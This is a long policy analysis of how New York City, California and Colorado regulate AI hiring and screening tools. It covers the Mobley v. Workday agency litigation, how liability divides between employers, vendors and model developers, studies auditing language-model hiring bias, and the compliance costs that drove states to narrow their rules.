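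Statutes written for AI haven't been faster so far. New York City has apparently announced no penalty in more than three years of enforcing Local Law 144, and xAI's lawsuit has paused enforcement of Colorado's act before the act takes effect.

It is hard to measure how much either kind of law deters companies that nobody has sued. A lender that saw a 5 percent chance of a $2.5 million settlement would have reason to spend up to $125,000 to avoid it. The bias-testing companies expected lower sales, which suggests that the risk of disparate impact liability did lead lenders to buy tests, although the companies needed to claim a loss to sue. Local Law 144's penalties are lower than these settlements, but a violation is easier to prove.

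Older law applies to many kinds of companies and any technology, but it covers only certain harms. For example, software that misreads one in ten applications at random harms every group equally, so a disparate impact claim would fail. Colorado's rights to an explanation and to correct wrong data could help applicants whose applications were misread.

The newer statutes could also help applicants get evidence for claims under older laws. If a Colorado landlord refuses someone like Louis after the act takes effect, she can ask for details of the software and its data. If the landlord complies, she would have these details before filing a discrimination suit, but she still wouldn't know how the score treats other applicants of her race.

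A New Jersey employment bill, A4981, would require independent assessments of workplace monitoring and decision-making systems before employers use them. Brodner reported that an Assembly committee heard competing testimony from unions and businesses in November but did not vote on the bill.

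## Reaching the vendor and the maker of the underlying model

SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions, while the company managing the apartment Louis applied for told her it couldn't override SafeRent's result. Hiring can involve more companies, because one may sell the software, another may set it up and a third may supply the language model that reads the résumés.

### Four firms behind one rejection

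Suppose a grocery chain with stores in New York City, Denver and Los Angeles uses a vendor's recruitment software to hire shift supervisors. A consulting firm set up the software for the chain, wrote the prompt (the instructions a language model follows to score each application) and chose a minimum score of 70 out of 100. A fourth company developed the model and charges the vendor for using it. A 52-year-old man applies, scores 64 and gets a rejection email 11 minutes later.

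Contracts can divide the records in different ways, but a typical split might look like this:

| Firm | What it holds | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grocery chain | Applications, interview and hiring records, any data on race or sex that applicants volunteered | The model's training data and perhaps the prompt |
| Software vendor | The prompt in use, plus scores and logs for all its customers | The model's training data and the recruiters' reasons for hiring someone |
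| Consulting firm | A copy of the original prompt and its reasons for choosing 70 | Anything that happened after it finished the job |
| Model developer | The training data, a history of model versions and perhaps the vendor's recent requests | The minimum score and the names of the people hired |

To find out whether the man's age affected his score, an investigator would need his application, the prompt, the logs and access to the same version of the model. None of the four firms could answer the question from its own files.

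### Duties on the employer alone

For the New York City jobs, only the grocery chain has duties under Local Law 144. Starting with the employer makes sense because it chose to rely on the score, can stop doing so, and is the only one of the four the applicant has heard of.

An employer can also use its contract to get what the law doesn't require the vendor to provide. A large grocery chain might refuse to buy the software unless the vendor supplies data for the audit, but a restaurant with 12 employees probably doesn't have the bargaining power to do that. Even auditors have struggled to get data from vendors.

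The law also does little about defects that many employers share. Suppose 300 employers in the city use a vendor's standard prompt, and it penalizes gaps in employment. Each could comply with Local Law 144 by publishing its impact ratio, even a poor one. If one employer stopped using the software, the other 299 would still have the same prompt. Requiring the vendor to fix the prompt would help applicants at all 300.

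### Mobley v. Workday

The main test of whether existing law can reach a hiring vendor is a lawsuit by Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability. He applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the screening platform of Workday, a business software company, and was rejected every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

Federal employment discrimination law applies to an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates for employers, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). But she found it plausible that Workday was an agent, since employers had allegedly delegated to its software the job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others.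 A company would not be an agent merely because it sold a spreadsheet program that an employer then used to filter out everyone over 40.

An agent normally acts under someone else's control, which is a problem for Mobley because employers can't see how Workday's software calculates its scores. The legal scholar Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that employers still have the right to control the software because they can switch off a feature, override a result or end the contract, even if they rarely do.

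The theory is harder to apply when a recruiter sees a recommendation and makes the final decision. Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost always followed the software, and suggests that a very fast rejection is evidence that nobody reviewed the application. A rejection email after 11 minutes does suggest that, but it doesn't show that an AI score caused the rejection. The man could have been rejected under the employer's own rule, such as a license requirement.

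Lin later let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. Since then, most of the argument has been about who can sue and under which laws.

| Date | What Lin decided |
| --- | --- |
| July 2024 | The claim that Workday acted as an agent could continue, but the claims of intentional discrimination could not |
| May 2025 | Lawyers could notify other older applicants and invite them to join the age claim |
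| July 2025 | The age claim also covered AI features from HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024 |
| March 2026 | Job applicants could bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law |
| June 2026 | The claims under California law could continue because Workday has its headquarters there |

*Sources: Chang; HR Dive; Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit**

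None of these rulings established that Workday's software discriminated. In July 2024 Lin had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true. In May 2025 she applied a lenient test that required "substantial allegations" that the applicants were in a similar position (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Workday correctly described that ruling as preliminary and based on allegations (People of Color in Tech, 2026).

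Mobley could still lose the age claim if the March 2026 ruling is appealed, and Workday has asked for permission to appeal early. Two federal appeals courts have held that the age law doesn't allow job applicants to bring disparate impact claims, as HR Dive noted. If a higher court agreed with Workday, the claim would fail regardless of how Workday's software treats older applicants.

Lin has also allowed a claim that hiring software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave, but dismissed one plaintiff's race claim (Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*).

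### The fight over evidence

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up this group and to reject the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reported that Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

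Workday says that more than 11,500 organizations use its software and that each one chooses whether to turn on the AI features and how to configure them. It argues that a judge could therefore decide only job by job whether it had acted as an agent. CoreLogic avoided liability in the Connecticut housing case partly because the landlord had chosen the settings. If Lin accepts a similar argument, few applicants will sue, because each would have to pay lawyers and experts to investigate a single rejection.

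Workday also argues that, for most of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. But applicants can't see whether an employer has turned on a feature, so Lin's July 2025 order put the burden on Workday, which has the records. Workday could exclude a customer only if it showed that the customer had received no scores or rankings, or had never used them to screen anyone.

Workday also argues that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This comparison shows very little. Suppose older applicants get interviews for 4 percent of their applications without the feature and 2 percent with it. The feature would halve their chances, but the share of applications ending in rejection or silence would rise only from 96 to 98 percent, and few applicants would notice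 the difference.

The plaintiffs' more serious problem is connecting a feature to worse outcomes for older people, which they will need to do to win. Workday says that their expert did not analyze age, because the data they obtained before trial doesn't include applicants' ages. It also says that the expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. New York City's audits wouldn't supply the missing evidence, since they report ratios by sex and race but not by age.

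In a January 2026 complaint against another vendor, Eightfold AI, applicants relied instead on the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law, as Chang explained. Eightfold recommends candidates to recruiters but doesn't reject anyone itself, so it would be harder to treat as an agent.

### California's definition of an agent

California has written the agency theory into its civil rights regulations, which took effect in October 2025. The regulations define an agent as anyone who acts for an employer, "directly or indirectly", in a function that employers traditionally perform, including through an automated tool. Proskauer's *California's New AI Employment Regulations Are Set to Go Into Effect* (2025) cites companies hired to recruit and screen applicants as an example. California's civil rights law treats these agents as employers.

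For the Los Angeles jobs, the vendor could therefore be liable for discrimination alongside the grocery chain. This would give the vendor a reason to test its standard prompt even if no customer asked. The California Civil Rights Council also warned that a test or puzzle game that reveals a disability may be an unlawful medical inquiry. Vendors usually design such games, so it makes sense for them to share responsibility.

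The consulting firm might be an agent too, because it chose the score below which the chain rejects people. The model developer probably isn't, because it answers the vendor's requests and may not know that the chain exists, but a plaintiff could cite the word "indirectly" to argue that it is. Chang concluded that a company that only publishes a model for others to download and run is not an agent, since no employer has delegated anything to it.

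Lin, California's regulators and Mobley's lawyers all agree on the theory, and Chang considers this strong evidence for it. But Mobley's lawyers are arguing for their client, and California finished its regulations after Lin's 2024 ruling. No court has yet decided, on a full set of evidence, whether a vendor is liable as an agent.

### What Colorado requires of developers

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 gives the vendor duties of its own, whether or not anyone suffers discrimination. From January 1, 2027, the vendor must tell the grocery chain the software's purpose, known harmful uses and limitations, and explain how to monitor it and review its results. The vendor must also describe the categories of training data "to the extent known". A vendor that bought access to another company's model may know very little about that data.

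The chain has to give the rejected applicant the software's name, version and data sources only to the extent that the vendor has provided this information. If the model developer told the vendor nothing, the applicant may never find out which model scored him.

The act can apply to the maker of a general-purpose model, but it offers several ways out. The Colorado General Assembly defined developers to include companies that make a component for a covered tool. A model developer can avoid the documentation duties if:

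- it didn't design, market or contract for its model to be part of such a tool
- it did, but didn't actually know that the vendor had built the model into one
- an unaffiliated company modified its product in a way that changed the intended use

The act requires actual knowledge, not just good reason to suspect, so a developer that never asks what its customers are building is in a better legal position than one that does. But a developer that published an article about its partnership with the recruitment vendor would find it hard to deny knowing what the vendor was building.

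The act also excludes chatbots and similar technology if no one markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids using their output for such decisions. The law firm ZwillGen expects most general-purpose chatbots to qualify.

Suppose a small business's recruiter ignores such a policy, pastes 50 résumés into a chatbot and asks it to rank them. The exclusion probably no longer applies, because someone now intends to use the chatbot in a hiring decision. The business becomes a deployer and must explain its rejections. But the chatbot's developer never offered the product for hiring, so it doesn't have to give the business any documentation. The policy seems to protect the developer even if the developer does little to enforce it.

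A version of the 2024 bill that led to Colorado's earlier act would have required developers of general-purpose models to keep specified documentation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *SB205* (2024). The 2026 act has no separate duty of this kind.

If the applicant sues for discrimination, the court must divide fault between the chain and the vendor. If his losses are $100,000 and the vendor is 40 percent at fault, its share is $40,000. The vendor is liable only if the chain used the software in a way the vendor intended, advertised, configured or contracted for. The act's rule for dividing fault mentions only deployers and developers, so it is unclear who would bear the share of a model maker that doesn't count as a developer.

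The act also voids contract terms that make one firm pay for the other's discrimination. Chang argues that vendors can manage liability because they and employers can decide by contract who pays. That may be true elsewhere, but in Colorado a vendor with more bargaining power than its customer can't use the contract to make the customer pay for the vendor's discrimination, although the vendor can still buy insurance.

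| Firm | New York City, Local Law 144 | California, civil rights regulations | Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grocery chain | Bias audit and notice | No discrimination; four years of records | Notice, explanation, correction and human review |
| Software vendor | None | Liable for discrimination if it is the chain's agent | Documentation, notice of updates and records |
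| Consulting firm | None | Possibly an agent | None, unless it turns other software into a hiring tool |
| Model developer | None | Probably not an agent | Documentation only if it offers the model for such tools and knows about this one |

*Sources: City of New York; Proskauer; Colorado General Assembly*

### Testing a general-purpose model

A fixed scoring tool might give an applicant 10 points for each year of experience and 20 for a license. It gives the same résumé the same score until someone changes the points. A general-purpose model's score can also depend on the wording of the prompt, the job, the other documents it reads and the model version.

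In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old. They obtained real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district and used the 801 that had both a résumé and a video interview. For each application, they gave the models a job description, the résumé and a transcript of the interview, and asked for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

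To separate the effect of race and sex from that of qualifications, the researchers made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. The versions differed in name, pronouns and other signals of identity. This produced 6,408 applications for each of eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

The models rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones, though the differences were smaller for Mistral's models. Other studies from the same period found bias in the opposite direction, so the result doesn't show that language models in general favor these groups.

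The researchers also compared pass rates for the real applicants, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants when the minimum rating was 5, but white applicants passed more often when it was 4, and the groups were nearly equal when it was 3. The estimates were imprecise, but they suggest that an employer could reverse the direction of a disparity by changing the minimum rating, without the model developer knowing.

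Changes to the prompt mattered less in this study. Gaebler and colleagues reworded it four times, left out the interviews, replaced the district with a mostly white one in West Virginia, and told GPT-3.5 to follow federal guidelines against discrimination, but the general pattern remained. Removing names and pronouns from the real applications also had little effect on the pass rates. The remaining text revealed a lot about applicants' race and sex, so a vendor can't assume that deleting names solves the problem.

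Context had a larger effect in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), which tested several newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A simple instruction not to discriminate, which earlier work had suggested could remove bias, stopped working when the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percent between groups, in favor of Black and female candidates.

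The researchers reduced these gaps, usually to less than 1 percent, by changing how the model represented race and sex internally. An employer that uses a model only through a vendor's software can't do this, because it requires access to the model's internal workings. The developer has that access, and so does anyone who downloads a model and runs it themselves.

Both studies measured what happens when only the signals of race and sex change. They didn't examine real hiring decisions, and companies have since released newer models. A vendor would have to test its own prompts with the model it uses.

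A large vendor could easily afford the computing power to do so. Suppose it has 40 prompts, three types of job and four model versions, or 480 combinations. Testing 6,408 applications for each takes about 3.1 million assessments, which would cost about $31,000 at one cent each. The harder part for an outside auditor would be getting the prompts and a realistic set of applications, both of which would require the vendor's cooperation.

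### When an audit goes out of date

A yearly bias audit covers a particular model, prompt, minimum score and group of applicants, so it can be out of date the day after publication. Employers need new results whenever a change to any of these would noticeably alter which applicants pass.

Even an update that changes every score by the same amount can do this. Suppose men's scores average 72 and women's 70, both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the grocery chain keeps its minimum of 70. About 58 percent of men and 50 percent of women pass, so the impact ratio is 0.86. A new version of the model then lowers every score by eight points. Now about 27 percent of men and 21 percent of women pass, and the ratio falls to 0.77.

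The city's test for scoring tools would not detect the change, because the median it uses as a cutoff also falls by eight points. With equal numbers of men and women, the ratio is about 0.85 before and after the update.

Colorado's act addresses part of this problem by requiring developers to tell deployers about significant updates. The duty covers changes to model parameters and default settings, but not routine maintenance. The act doesn't require anyone to repeat a test after such a notice, whereas the Earnest settlement requires new tests after a model update.

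The notices also might not reach the chain. If the model's maker doesn't count as a developer under the act, it has no duty to tell the vendor about an update. And if the consulting firm rewrites the chain's prompt, the vendor has no update to report. The chain would then have to realize on its own that its old results no longer apply.

The vendor could catch many of these changes cheaply by keeping 500 old applications and scoring them again whenever someone changed the model or the prompt. If 40 of them crossed the minimum score in either direction, the change would have altered 8 percent of the decisions, and the chain should pay for a new audit. The chain would be reassured if only one or two crossed.

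This works only while someone can run both versions. Once a developer retires a model, an investigator may be unable to reproduce the score, even with the original résumé and prompt. The Mobley plaintiffs want to cover six years of applications, and many AI products change several times in that period, so the vendor should save each score with the prompt and model version behind it. The version records that Colorado developers must keep for three years will help, but they don't include the scores.

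### Dividing the duties

Employers know the job, the minimum score and who got hired, so they are best placed to measure the tool's effect on applicants. They can't find out how the model was trained, and most can't repair it. Model developers know much more about the model, but if a developer had to guarantee fair results in hiring, those results would depend on prompts and minimum scores it never sees. It might ban the use of its model for hiring in its usage policy, which would protect the developer without stopping many recruiters.

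The vendor should do most of the testing. It knows its product is for hiring, can see the prompts and can compare results across customers. The grocery chain would report its own pass rates at the minimum score it uses, since the vendor's average could hide a problem at the chain. The consulting firm should have to keep a record of what it changed and why.

The model developer could have a smaller duty that applies whether or not it knows its model is used in hiring. It would give every business customer a version identifier, notice before changing or retiring a model, and enough access to test the new version first. These steps are useful whatever the customer is building. Because every customer would get them, a developer would gain nothing by not asking how its model is used. A developer that markets its model for hiring should have to do more and share liability.

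Developers that let people download their models are a partial exception, because they often don't know who the users are and so can't notify them. But a downloaded model doesn't change until the firm running it replaces it, so the firm can track versions itself.

Dividing the duties lets each firm blame another for a bad result. Courts and regulators can limit this by making the firm that holds a record produce it or lose on the disputed issue, much as Lin required Workday to show which customers had never used its scores.

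## Compliance costs and the cutting back of rules

Auditing systems, explaining decisions and saving scores cost money, and businesses cited that cost when they opposed the rules, before most of the rules took effect. California narrowed its rules on automated decisions in 2025, and Colorado repealed and replaced its act in 2026. California published a cost estimate for its rules, but Colorado did not.

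### A budget for two employers

An employer that screens applicants with software may face seven kinds of cost: finding out which tools the law covers, legal advice, bias audits, notices and explanations, human reviews, record-keeping, and the risk of a lawsuit. Suppose a small employer and a large one both hire in New York City and Denver. The small one has one covered tool and rejects 500 applicants a year, while the large one has 20 and rejects 50,000. Both offer human review in both cities, though only Colorado requires it.

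The hourly prices below come from CPPA (2024), the California Privacy Protection Agency's official assessment of what its rules would cost. The numbers of hours are all assumptions, as is the 3 percent share of rejected applicants who ask for a review.

| Task | Hourly price | Small employer: hours | Small employer: cost | Large employer: hours | Large employer: cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
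| Finding covered tools | $42.67 (compliance officer) | 10 | $427 | 400 | $17,068 |
| Legal review | $100.61 (lawyer) | 20 | $2,012 | 300 | $30,183 |
| Bias audits, 40 hours per tool | $150 for the small employer, $290 for the large one (outside auditor) | 40 | $6,000 | 800 | $232,000 |
| Notices and explanations | $91.14 (software developer) | 40 | $3,646 | 400 | $36,456 |
| Human reviews, one hour each | $42.67 (compliance officer) | 15 | $640 | 1,500 | $64,005 |
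| Records | $25.91 (office staff) | 20 | $518 | 500 | $12,955 |
| First-year total | | 145 | $13,243 | 3,900 | $392,667 |

*Source for hourly prices: CPPA*

The small employer pays about $26 per rejected applicant and the large one about $8, because some of the work takes nearly as long for 500 applicants as for 5,000. The totals use early 2023 wages without overhead for staff time, so they are probably too low for an employer that hires outside lawyers. The auditors' rates are for cybersecurity audits, so a bias audit could cost more or less.

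The small employer's total cost depends most on how much work the notices take. The CPPA assumed that a business of any size would need 240 to 360 hours of a developer's time to comply with its rules on automated decisions. Using that estimate instead of 40 hours would raise the total to between $31,000 and $42,000. An employer whose vendor supplies a finished notice and a form for requests might need only a few hours.

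In the second year, employers have to repeat the audits, reviews and record-keeping, but most of the other work is done. If that other work costs 30 percent of what it did in the first year, the small employer pays about $9,000, or 68 percent of its first-year total, and the large one pays about $334,000, or 85 percent. The CPPA assumed that later years would cost only 15 to 30 percent as much as the first, even for its yearly cybersecurity audits. That seems too low for any rule that requires a new audit every year.

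The table leaves out lawsuits because their cost is so uncertain. A 1 percent yearly chance of a suit that costs $500,000 would add $5,000 to the small employer's budget, an increase of more than a third. Most of that risk comes from older discrimination law and would exist without the newer rules. They add only the chance that a published audit or an explanation prompts a suit nobody would otherwise have brought.

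### Paying again in another state

An employer that expands into another state can reuse its list of tools, its records system and most of what it knows about its software. But it has to rewrite its notices, and it needs another legal review because each state defines a covered tool differently. Suppose the small employer starts hiring in Illinois, which requires notice but no audit. If the legal review costs as much as before and the notices take a quarter of the original work, the employer pays about $2,900 more, or 22 percent of its first-year budget. Adding a state does not by itself raise the cost of human reviews, which depends on the number of applicants.

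States can reduce the repeated work by accepting each other's documents. CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that a business can reuse a privacy risk assessment it wrote for another state to meet California's requirement, if it adds whatever is missing. The agency based its example of such reuse on Colorado's privacy rules. It also gave businesses 30 days to hand over an assessment on request, partly because Colorado does.

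### California's estimates before and after

California's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) are part of a package that also requires cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments. Citing the cost of the whole package as the cost of regulating automated decisions therefore overstates it. CPPA's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) estimated the package's first-year cost at $3.5 billion, of which the ADMT rules accounted for $835 million.

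The agency didn't know how many businesses used ADMT. It estimated that the state's privacy act covered 52,326 businesses, and calculated the cost if the ADMT rules applied to 25, 50 or 100 percent of them. It estimated the work would cost each business $21,874 to $32,810, which is what a software developer earns for four to six hours a day over 60 working days. The $835 million is the average of the three scenarios.

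In May 2025 California's privacy regulator limited its automated decisionmaking rules to tools that replace or substantially replace human decisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reported that the regulator then took a second round of comments and changed nothing in response.

| | Proposal, August 2024 | Final rules, 2025 |
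| --- | --- | --- |
| Businesses covered by the ADMT rules | 13,082 to 52,326 | 5,233 |
| Ten-year cost of the ADMT rules | About $2.0 to $3.1 billion | $448 million |
| Ten-year cost of the whole package | $9.7 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Ten-year benefits of the whole package | $186 billion | $282 billion |

*Source: CPPA. The ten-year ADMT cost of the proposal is calculated from the agency's figures for the first year and for later years.*

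The estimated cost of the ADMT rules fell by roughly 80 percent, almost entirely because the final rules cover fewer businesses. The cost for each covered business barely changed, from between $64,000 and $101,000 over ten years under the proposal to about $86,000 under the final rules. The agency based its new estimate that 10 percent of businesses would be covered on its "knowledge and expertise", so the size of the saving depends largely on guesses about how many businesses each version covers.

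Some of the savings on cybersecurity audits come from a change in the agency's estimate and don't reduce what any business pays. The agency decided that every business should already be using a recognized security framework, because existing law requires reasonable security, so it cut the estimated cost of an audit by 30 percent for all of them.

### What the estimates left out

The CPPA's cost estimate is too low for several reasons. The agency counted only the costs its rules added to those of existing law. It noted that a full risk assessment usually takes several people months but counted just 120 hours per business, for organizing information the business should already have. It acknowledged that a business might need several assessments but didn't estimate how many, reasoning that the first would account for most of the cost. It also counted no lost revenue for businesses that have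 to give up a use of personal data.

Other assumptions make the estimate too high. The agency assumed that every small business in certain industries handles the data of at least 100,000 people or households. Leaving out those with fewer than five employees would have cut the number of small businesses in the estimate from 26,974 to 5,541. The agency also made no deduction for businesses that already comply with similar laws in Colorado or Europe.

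The largest omission from the $282 billion benefit estimate is the benefit of the rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The whole estimate comes from preventing cybercrime, which has nothing to do with whether a lender's software is fair. The agency said it couldn't put a number on reduced discrimination or greater transparency.

The California Chamber of Commerce disputed the cybercrime figure. Its *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) reports that a consulting firm the chamber hired concluded that the agency had understated the costs and overstated the savings, and that the state would lose money overall. The chamber had an interest in that conclusion, but it was probably right about the savings. The agency expected the package to prevent $111 billion in losses in 2037, about 50 times the $2.2 billion that Californians reported losing to cybercrime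 in 2023. Many victims never report their losses, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The estimated benefits also rose by $96 billion after the agency had weakened the rules. The original estimate covered 2027 to 2036, with benefits growing by about 52 percent a year. Shifting the same forecast to 2028 through 2037 drops a year worth $1.5 billion and adds one worth about $101 billion. That alone would raise the total from $186 billion to about $285 billion.

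The ADMT rules cost about $45 million a year, and there is no official estimate of their benefits, but we can calculate how many wrong decisions they would have to correct to cover that cost. If each correction is worth $1,000 to the person affected, which is an invented figure, the rules would have to correct about 45,000 decisions a year, or nine per covered business. If each is worth $10,000, which is plausible for a job or a mortgage, fewer than one per business would be enough.

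Businesses still objected after the narrowing. In comments that the CPPA published, the California Association of Realtors warned that audits and risk assessments could cost tens of thousands of dollars per business and that consumers would end up paying. CPPA's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* gives a similar estimate for the whole package of rules, with a typical business paying $6,058 to $65,312 initially and $20,431 in each later year.

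The state expects to spend far less than businesses do. The same form lists $129,035 a year in additional agency costs to answer complaints and process the documents that businesses submit, or about $2.50 for each covered business.

### Colorado's first act and its replacement

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. According to Lowenstein Sandler (2026), the law also required deployers to have a risk management program and to write an impact assessment when they started using a high-risk system and every year afterward. Developers had to publish an inventory of their systems and tell the attorney general about any discrimination risk within 90 days of discovering it.

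When Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI Act, he warned that it created a "complex compliance regime", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, and he soon formed a working group to revise it. Legislators later postponed the act's start from February to June 30, 2026.

xAI sued on April 9, 2026, arguing that the act was unconstitutional. On April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the case, alleging that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It objected that companies would have to prevent unintentional disparate impact by race and sex, while the act exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

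That argument is open to doubt. A lender can reduce a disparity without treating any applicant differently because of race, by dropping a variable that predicts little, as Earnest did with college default rates. The department would have a better case against a law that required equal results for every group.

Colorado never defended the act before a judge. Attorney General Phil Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the deadlines in the case, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), his order bars investigations and penalties for violations that occur up to two weeks after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

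The order also covers any act that replaced the first one during the 2026 legislative session, and it permanently bars penalties for some violations. If the court ruled on March 1, 2027, for example, an employer that had ignored the new act from January 1 to March 15 could never be penalized for doing so, even if Colorado won. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended in October.

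Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 14, five weeks after xAI sued. The new act relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review. It passed both houses by large majorities. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both acts, called the first "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). He said he had perhaps been a little ahead of his time.

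The 2024 act never took effect, so it is evidence about how hard such a rule is to pass and keep, but not about what the rule would have done. No employer ever had to write an impact assessment under the act, so nobody knows what the assessments would have cost or how much discrimination they would have uncovered. The claims that the act would have driven companies out of Colorado and that it would have protected applicants are both untested.

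### A short time to prepare

Weiser's office published draft rules for the new act in August 2026 and a revised draft on October 6. It held a hearing on October 26 and adopted the rules on November 19. That left businesses 43 days before the act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had asked for at least 12 months after the final rules, or for the duties to be phased in. Weiser's office offered only its stated plan to start with egregious violations and use discretion while businesses adjusted. Crenshaw, speaking for the Chamber, complained that the office had published no quantitative analysis of the rules' costs, and that without one nobody could judge whether the schedule was realistic.

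The complaint about the missing analysis is fair. The same office had published a cost-benefit analysis of its earlier privacy rules, which CPPA (2024) cited as a helpful reference in preparing its own. Even a rough estimate would have helped the office decide whether to exempt the smallest employers, who currently have no exemption. The shortage of time matters less now than when the Chamber wrote, as long as the court order prevents the state from penalizing anyone.

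### The federal order and preemption

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) explains that the order sets out a process for discouraging, challenging and possibly preempting state AI laws. The order also created an AI Litigation Task Force. In March 2026 the administration followed the order with a framework for federal legislation, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026).

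An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't cancel a state law. Canceling one requires Congress to pass an overriding statute, an agency to make a valid rule under an existing statute, or a court to find the law unconstitutional. In Colorado, the Justice Department argued that the state's law violated equal protection, not that federal law preempted it. The replacement act imposes no duty to prevent disparate impact, so there is little basis for an equal protection claim against it. A company could still argue that the new act unlawfully forces it to disclose information.

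Federal criticism of Colorado's 2024 act continued after the state repealed it. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July, two months after the repeal, on a federal proposal that specifically mentioned the state's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

Congress doesn't appear to have passed a law preempting state AI rules as of early December 2026. In June two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that the bill would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. New York City's audit rule would probably survive such a law, because it regulates how employers use a tool. Colorado's documentation duties for developers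 would be easier to challenge, and state laws on frontier developers would be the most vulnerable to preemption.

The courts have not resolved much either. In July xAI asked a federal court to block Minnesota's ban on software that creates fake nude images of people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. The court refused in September, and xAI appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge relied mainly on the lack of irreparable harm and on xAI's delay of nearly three months after the governor signed the law. xAI's claim concerned free speech, so the ruling does little to settle whether Colorado's act is valid. But Minnesota opposed the request and kept its law in force during the suit, while Colorado agreed not to enforce its own.

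### Why the states retreated

People have offered four explanations for the narrowing: the rules cost too much, they were legally doubtful, industry lobbied against them, and the federal government threatened the states.

The Chamber, CalChamber and the realtors all stress cost. California's figures suggest that the cost is modest for a large business. The midpoint of the agency's estimate for ADMT is about $27,000 in the first year, or 0.1 percent of revenue for a business that takes in $28 million a year. Colorado's act also covers employers with only a few workers, who would find a similar bill much harder to pay. Nobody has shown what the 2024 act would have cost these small employers.

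Legal doubts contributed to the cutbacks in both states. Alastair Mactaggart, a board member of the California agency, thought the proposal went further than the statute allowed, according to the consumer group Consumer Watchdog. National Law Review (2025) reported that the revised draft also addressed possible constitutional problems with the risk assessments. In Colorado, Weiser was skeptical of the act before the Justice Department got involved, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

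Davis Wright Tremaine attributed Colorado's revision partly to "extensive pushback by industry" and xAI's suit. Consumer Watchdog thinks the California agency got "cold feet". CalChamber claimed the opposite, that the agency had ignored 400 pages of comments as well as requests for changes from Governor Gavin Newsom and about two dozen legislators. That claim is hard to reconcile with an 80 percent cut in the estimated cost of the ADMT rules. Businesses got much of what they wanted in California, though not everything.

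The federal threat can't have started the retreat. California finished its rules in September 2025, three months before the executive order, and Polis had criticized Colorado's act 19 months before the order. The federal government may have affected the timing in Colorado. After the Justice Department intervened in the suit, Jenner & Block said the suit might lead to new efforts to amend the act, and the legislature replaced it within three weeks. But Colorado lawmakers had been working on a revision since 2024, and the approaching June 30 start gave them a separate reason to hurry.

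Industry complaints about cost are the explanation that best fits the record in both states, and the lawsuit then made Colorado's first act harder to save. Real costs are hard to separate from lobbying because most claims about their size come from the businesses that would pay them, but the cuts themselves offer some evidence. Colorado removed the expensive duties and kept a broad definition of who is covered, as one would expect if legislators were worried about the burden on each firm. California kept the cost per covered business about the same and let most businesses out of the ADMT rules.

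Consumer groups argue that the cuts removed protections as well as paperwork. Consumer Watchdog objected to California changing the definition of ADMT from technology that can "facilitate" a decision to technology that can "replace" one. The group expects companies to escape the rules by having people monitor decisions in name only. EPIC criticized Colorado's draft rules on similar grounds.

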